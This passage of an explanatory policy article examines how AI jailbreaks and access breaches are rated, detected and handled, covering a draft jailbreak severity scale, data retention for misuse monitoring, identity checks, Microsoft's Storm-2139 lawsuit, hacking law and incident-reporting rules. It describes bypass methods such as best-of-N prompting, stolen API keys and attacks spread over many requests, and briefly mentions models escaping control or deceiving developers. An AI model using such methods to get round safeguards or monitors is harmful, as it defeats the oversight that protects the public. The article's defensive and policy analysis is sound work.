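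CVSS also shows that a severity score can be a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. Security teams now supplement it with an estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has stopped basing its repair rules for federal agencies on CVSS scores and uses a decision procedure instead.

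CJS has a similar gap. Ease of weaponization and discoverability help predict whether attackers will use a jailbreak, but none of the axes measures whether they already do. In its June outline, Anthropic gave active use against power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class. Under the July draft, a reviewer could raise the level for such use but doesn't have to.

Resilient Cyber also says a jailbreak's rating should depend on what the model can reach, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. This is right when an attacker hijacks someone else's agent. The model's access matters less for the misuse CJS was designed for, in which attackers use their own accounts to get help and supply the tools themselves.

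The article's other main objection is that AI developers control the scale. Software companies often score their own flaws, but they don't control CVSS, the scale they use. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, to maintain the jailbreak scale. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers jailbreaks as well as problems such as poisoned training data. The article's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

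### Why the scale does not fit an access breach

The Discord group that reached Claude Mythos Preview used a contractor's access rather than a jailbreak. A CJS level for that incident would not be much use to an investigator, because it could come out as either trivial or extremely serious depending on what the reviewer scored. The group reportedly made simple websites, and scoring those would give a capability gain of zero. If the reviewer instead scored what the model could have done with its filters off, capability gain and breadth would be close to the maximum.

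To judge how severe an access breach is, an investigator needs to know which version of the model the intruder reached, who they were, how long they had access and what they did with the model. An hour on a filtered model is a small problem even if the intruder is a professional spy, but a month on an unfiltered one could be a disaster. A stolen copy of the weights would be even worse.

A scale based on consequences fits better. In *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, Matthews describes one that the US government has for cyber incidents. It runs from level zero, for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to level five, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. If the Discord group's account is true, its use of Mythos Preview would be near the bottom.

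Even this scale would need care with a fresh breach, because there may be no consequences to measure yet on the day someone steals a model's weights. Investigators should record what the intruder could do as well as what they have done, and revise the rating as they examine the logs. If a thief uses a stolen account to jailbreak Fable 5, the breach and the jailbreak need separate ratings.

### Adoption up to December 2026

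Anthropic published the CJS scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. Barton-Cooper and Gleave called on other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. By early December 2026, no other developer was publicly known to have rated a jailbreak of its own model on the scale.

The clearest sign of wider interest came in November, when Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three CJS axes. It is unconfirmed whether the proposal revises Anthropic's draft or is a separate system. A scale run by the Forum would make ratings easier to compare between companies, but it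 would still be owned by the companies being rated.

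## What do developers and the law do about a bypass?

A severity rating helps a developer decide how quickly to act. What to repair depends on which safeguard failed.

After an access breach, the developer can revoke the key and close the accounts within minutes, but the weakness that let the intruder in remains. When the Discord group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor, closing that contractor's account would still have left a vendor environment from which someone could reach an off-limits model. A lasting fix is to limit which models each vendor's systems can reach and to end contractors' permissions when their work ends.

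A filter bypass takes longer to fix, because the developer needs examples of the technique to retrain the filter. Retraining stops only future use. To find out whether anyone has already used the technique, the developer has to search past traffic, if it kept any. Anthropic was lucky with the timing of the Amazon finding, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and almost everything users had asked it was still within the company's 30-day retention period. If someone reports a bypass a year after a model's launch, a developer with the same retention period can search only the last month.

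Some bypasses need a response before a new filter is ready. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to start temporary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to have staff monitor its reporting channels around the clock.

Fixing a safety-training failure means changing the model itself. The developer trains it further on requests it should have refused, then checks that it hasn't started refusing harmless ones or become worse at other work. A new version can also be easier to persuade than the old one, as Franco found with Fable 5.1. During retraining, a filter can block the requests the model wrongly accepts.

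### Attacks spread over many requests

A filter that scores each exchange separately will miss an attack whose parts look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. A single blocked variation could be an innocent mistake, but hundreds are hard to explain that way.

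Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and such a user is twice as likely as anyone else to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the chance that a user is an attacker from 0.001% to 0.002%. If each question is independent evidence, ten raise it to about 1% and twenty to about 91%. The true figure would be much lower because real questions aren't independent. A network engineer, for example, might ask all twenty. But a system that keeps no record of earlier requests can't combine the evidence from them.

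This is why, since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days. Anthropic already kept conversations on its consumer plans, so the change affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer discards prompts and answers. The stored traffic also helps Anthropic study new jailbreaks and find harmless requests that its filters wrongly block. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen customer logins are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour over time.

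Anthropic said at launch that it would not use this data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. By default, no employee can read the conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic can reportedly keep flagged content for up to two years (Windows Report, *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*).

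### Objections to retention

Two days after the rule took effect, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the policy. Microsoft was worried that staff might put confidential information into the model. It imposed the limit even though it was one of Anthropic's partners and sold Claude models on its own cloud platform.

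Regulated businesses such as banks, law firms and drug companies had more specific problems, because they handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets companies use outside firms to store personal data under a suitable contract, so Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, is too strong as a general statement when it says that storing proprietary data in this way violates the GDPR. But a bank that has promised its clients something stricter can't ignore that promise.

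Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it said that retention could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and on 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which checks related conversations for misuse but sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or answers. The data stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls.

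Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of them. Warnings go straight to the customer's security team. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November. On Amazon's Bedrock and on Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

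In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for their internal applications, so the 30-day rule is still the default but no longer covers all Mythos-class traffic.

The new arrangement works well against a thief who has stolen a bank's key, since the bank has every reason to investigate, but badly if the customer is the attacker, who would receive the warning. Anthropic can reduce that risk by choosing carefully who is eligible. Pogorelec also reports that no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations or use them to train filters. So if someone gets past Fable's filter in one of these accounts, Anthropic won't have the example it needs to repair the filter unless the customer shares it. Anthropic has given up part of what it wanted retention for, probably because many customers would otherwise have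 stayed away.

### Identity checks

Identity checks make a ban harder to evade, because a banned user needs someone else's ID to open another account.

Anthropic's photo ID check also requires a live selfie for some consumer accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A business must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic accepts only original physical documents, not photocopies, screenshots or digital driving licences.

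OpenAI checks organisations that want to use its most advanced models through the API. When it introduced the checks in 2025, Singh reported in Business Standard that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. One ID can therefore verify about four organisations a year, so a reseller who wanted 1,000 verified organisations within a year would need about 250 people's documents. This requirement inconveniences resellers but doesn't stop them, given Qian's report that agents pay people in poorer countries to verify accounts.

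OpenAI checks members of its cybersecurity programme more thoroughly. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, bank-style customer checks, and signals such as device health. Since 1 September 2026, individual members without the required security key have had only ordinary access to ChatGPT.

Privacy is the main objection to these checks. Unlike a password, a face can't be changed after a leak. Persona, a company that specialises in such checks, stores the IDs and selfies for Anthropic, which views them on Persona's platform when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. OpenAI uses Persona too, so a single breach there could expose customers of both companies. Some legitimate users will also fail the checks. OpenAI lists blurry or expired documents and details that don't match the account among the common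 reasons for rejection.

The case for checking IDs is much stronger for models with their cyber filters lifted than for everyday use. Developers can reasonably ask a few thousand professionals who want help with exploits to identify themselves. If they checked everyone, they would collect a great deal of biometric data from people who only want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

### The Storm-2139 case

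Identity checks would have done little to stop the network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, because it used keys belonging to real customers. The customers had exposed the keys publicly, and the network collected them, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. The keys gave access to Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports that Microsoft discovered the breach in July 2024.

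A stolen key alone would have given the network only an ordinary customer's access, which did not include sexual images of celebrities. The network therefore combined the keys with software to bypass the content safeguards, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group altered what the services could do, then resold access with instructions for making illicit content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft did not name the celebrities and kept the images and prompts out of its court filings.

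Using the keys was an access breach, and generating each illicit image that the safeguards should have blocked was a filter bypass. Microsoft revoked the group's access and strengthened its security. Replacing the keys or improving the filter alone would not have been enough, as in the hypothetical case of the stolen Fable 5 account.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia, initially against ten unidentified people. It accused them of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, as well as laws on copyright circumvention, trade marks and racketeering, and made state-law claims such as trespass. The complaint was sealed until January 2025. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on. After the seizure became public, some members turned on each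 other, and people in the group's chat channels published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers.

In February 2025, Microsoft amended the complaint to name four people it accuses of developing the tools. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* lists them as Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft says that these four and two others built tools for the network, and that another ten people used the tools to make images. These are allegations in a civil case, not court findings.

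Microsoft also said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the US and elsewhere. Coverage of the amended complaint reports no judgment, damages or arrests. An American court can do little to a defendant who stays in Iran, so the seizure of the website may have been the most useful result.

### Authorisation and persuasion

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Using a stolen API key plainly falls under the statute because the user has no authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 likewise depends on whether the access was unauthorised.

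It is much harder to argue that someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account has exceeded authorised access, because the developer has agreed to let them send prompts and read the answers. In the leading US decision, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had looked up a number plate in an official database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department prohibited using it for that purpose. The Court described the test as whether the gates to the information were up or down for that person, meaning whether the person could access it at all.

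The decision could support either side in a jailbreak case. A defendant could say that the gates were open, since the account was valid and the model answered. On this view, a filter checks the content of a request rather than the user's right to make it, so breaking a rule about acceptable questions resembles the sergeant's misuse of the database. A prosecutor could reply that a filter is a technical barrier, and that bypassing it is closer to picking a lock than to breaking a workplace rule.

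The prosecutor's argument is probably stronger for Fable 5 than for most models, because Fable's cyber filter separates users with permission from users without it. Anthropic gives vetted customers answers about exploits that it blocks for everyone else. A filter on bomb-making instructions, by contrast, blocks them for every customer. Even for Fable, a court would have to accept that an answer the model writes on request is information the user obtained from the computer without being entitled to it.

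The Discord group is easier to classify because the contractor appears to have exceeded authorised access and the other members had none. However, if a misconfigured server allowed the contractor's account to use the model, a defence lawyer could argue that the contractor's access was authorised. In *Van Buren*, the Court left undecided whether only technical limits determine authorisation or whether contracts and policies do too.

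The same statute covers sending commands to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, where damage means impairing data or systems. A forbidden answer doesn't normally impair the developer's server, but a hidden instruction that makes someone else's AI agent delete files might qualify.

The Storm-2139 case is unlikely to settle whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access, because the network used stolen keys, which made its access unauthorised whatever it did to the filters. Microsoft's copyright claim addresses the bypass more directly. US law forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, but a filter on harmful images does not appear to control that kind of access.

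This uncertainty does not protect an attacker who uses the answer. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whether the exploit came from a jailbroken model, a vetted customer's account or a textbook.

### Contracts and researchers

Developers mostly enforce their rules through contracts. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures. If a customer breaks such a term, the developer can close the account without proving a crime. Suing for damages is less practical, since the developer would have to find the person and show what the breach cost.

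Researchers who test safeguards without an agreement break the same terms. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, meaning tests intended to find or fix flaws and designed to avoid harming the public. This policy helps, but it isn't a law, so the department can change it, and companies can still sue. It also concerns security flaws, and a prompt that makes a model produce racist text may not count as one.

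Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright rule against circumvention so that they could study generative AI models. The US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in 2024 because it was not convinced that the rule was holding the research back. Many researchers face a more immediate danger of losing their accounts, since a careful test of a jailbreak looks much like an attack in the developer's logs.

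A developer can remove most of these risks by giving permission in advance, as bug bounties do for work within their scope. Bug bounties leave out researchers who want to test something the company would rather not have tested. In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who do good-faith research, and that independent reviewers help decide who qualifies. Independent reviewers matter because a developer has a conflict of interest when it judges its critics. They would also help pseudonymous jailbreakers, who may be willing to explain their work to a reviewer but not to prove their identity to the company they are criticising.

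### Reporting duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

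An ordinary access breach or jailbreak does not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The other categories are a model escaping control and injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

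In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can meet this duty. The first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is due within two days after the provider learns that its model was involved. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights and cyberattacks, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

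| Event | California SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use a restricted model harmlessly | No report | Probably no report |
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days |
| A researcher demonstrates a jailbreak | No report | No report |
| A jailbroken model helps someone disable a power grid | Report only if the harm is catastrophic | Report within two days |

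As far as anyone knows, the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview belongs in the first row. The code would probably have covered GTG-1002's 2025 espionage campaign, because Claude was involved in successful cyberattacks. Under the code, a jailbreak alone doesn't require a report, but a report on a serious incident must describe any safeguards that failed or were circumvented.

Other laws, such as the GDPR, may apply to an access breach. If an intruder sees personal data in a customer's conversations, the company responsible for the data generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator.

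It makes sense not to require developers to report every jailbreak, since regulators would receive thousands of trivial reports. But California's rule is too narrow, because it doesn't require them to report a theft of weights until somebody is hurt. The thief could keep the file for a year before using it, and by then the authorities would have lost their best chance to warn likely targets.

In June 2026, Anthropic promised more than California requires. It said it would quickly notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards so that others could test them independently. The promise to notify applies even if no one has been hurt. But Anthropic decides what is significant, and it could withdraw the promise.

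### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't revoke users' keys or search their traffic. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example. In July 2026, after the model's release but before its weights came out, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, jointly examined its hacking abilities. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gave 27 July as the latest planned date for publishing the weights.

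In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading US models, according to Forkast. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or other offensive work.

Anyone with the weights can remove such safeguards, so the developer's last chance to limit misuse is before the weights are released. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The weights became public on 4 November.

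The model's success rate on the test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking after the removal, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill. A model that understands how software works can often find out how to break it without having studied attacks, and Moonshot could hardly remove programming skill from a model meant for programmers.

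Removing material might work better where a dangerous task depends on rare facts rather than general skill, as some work with pathogens may. Anyone who wants to train hacking material back in can easily find it, because security researchers publish a great deal of it for defenders.
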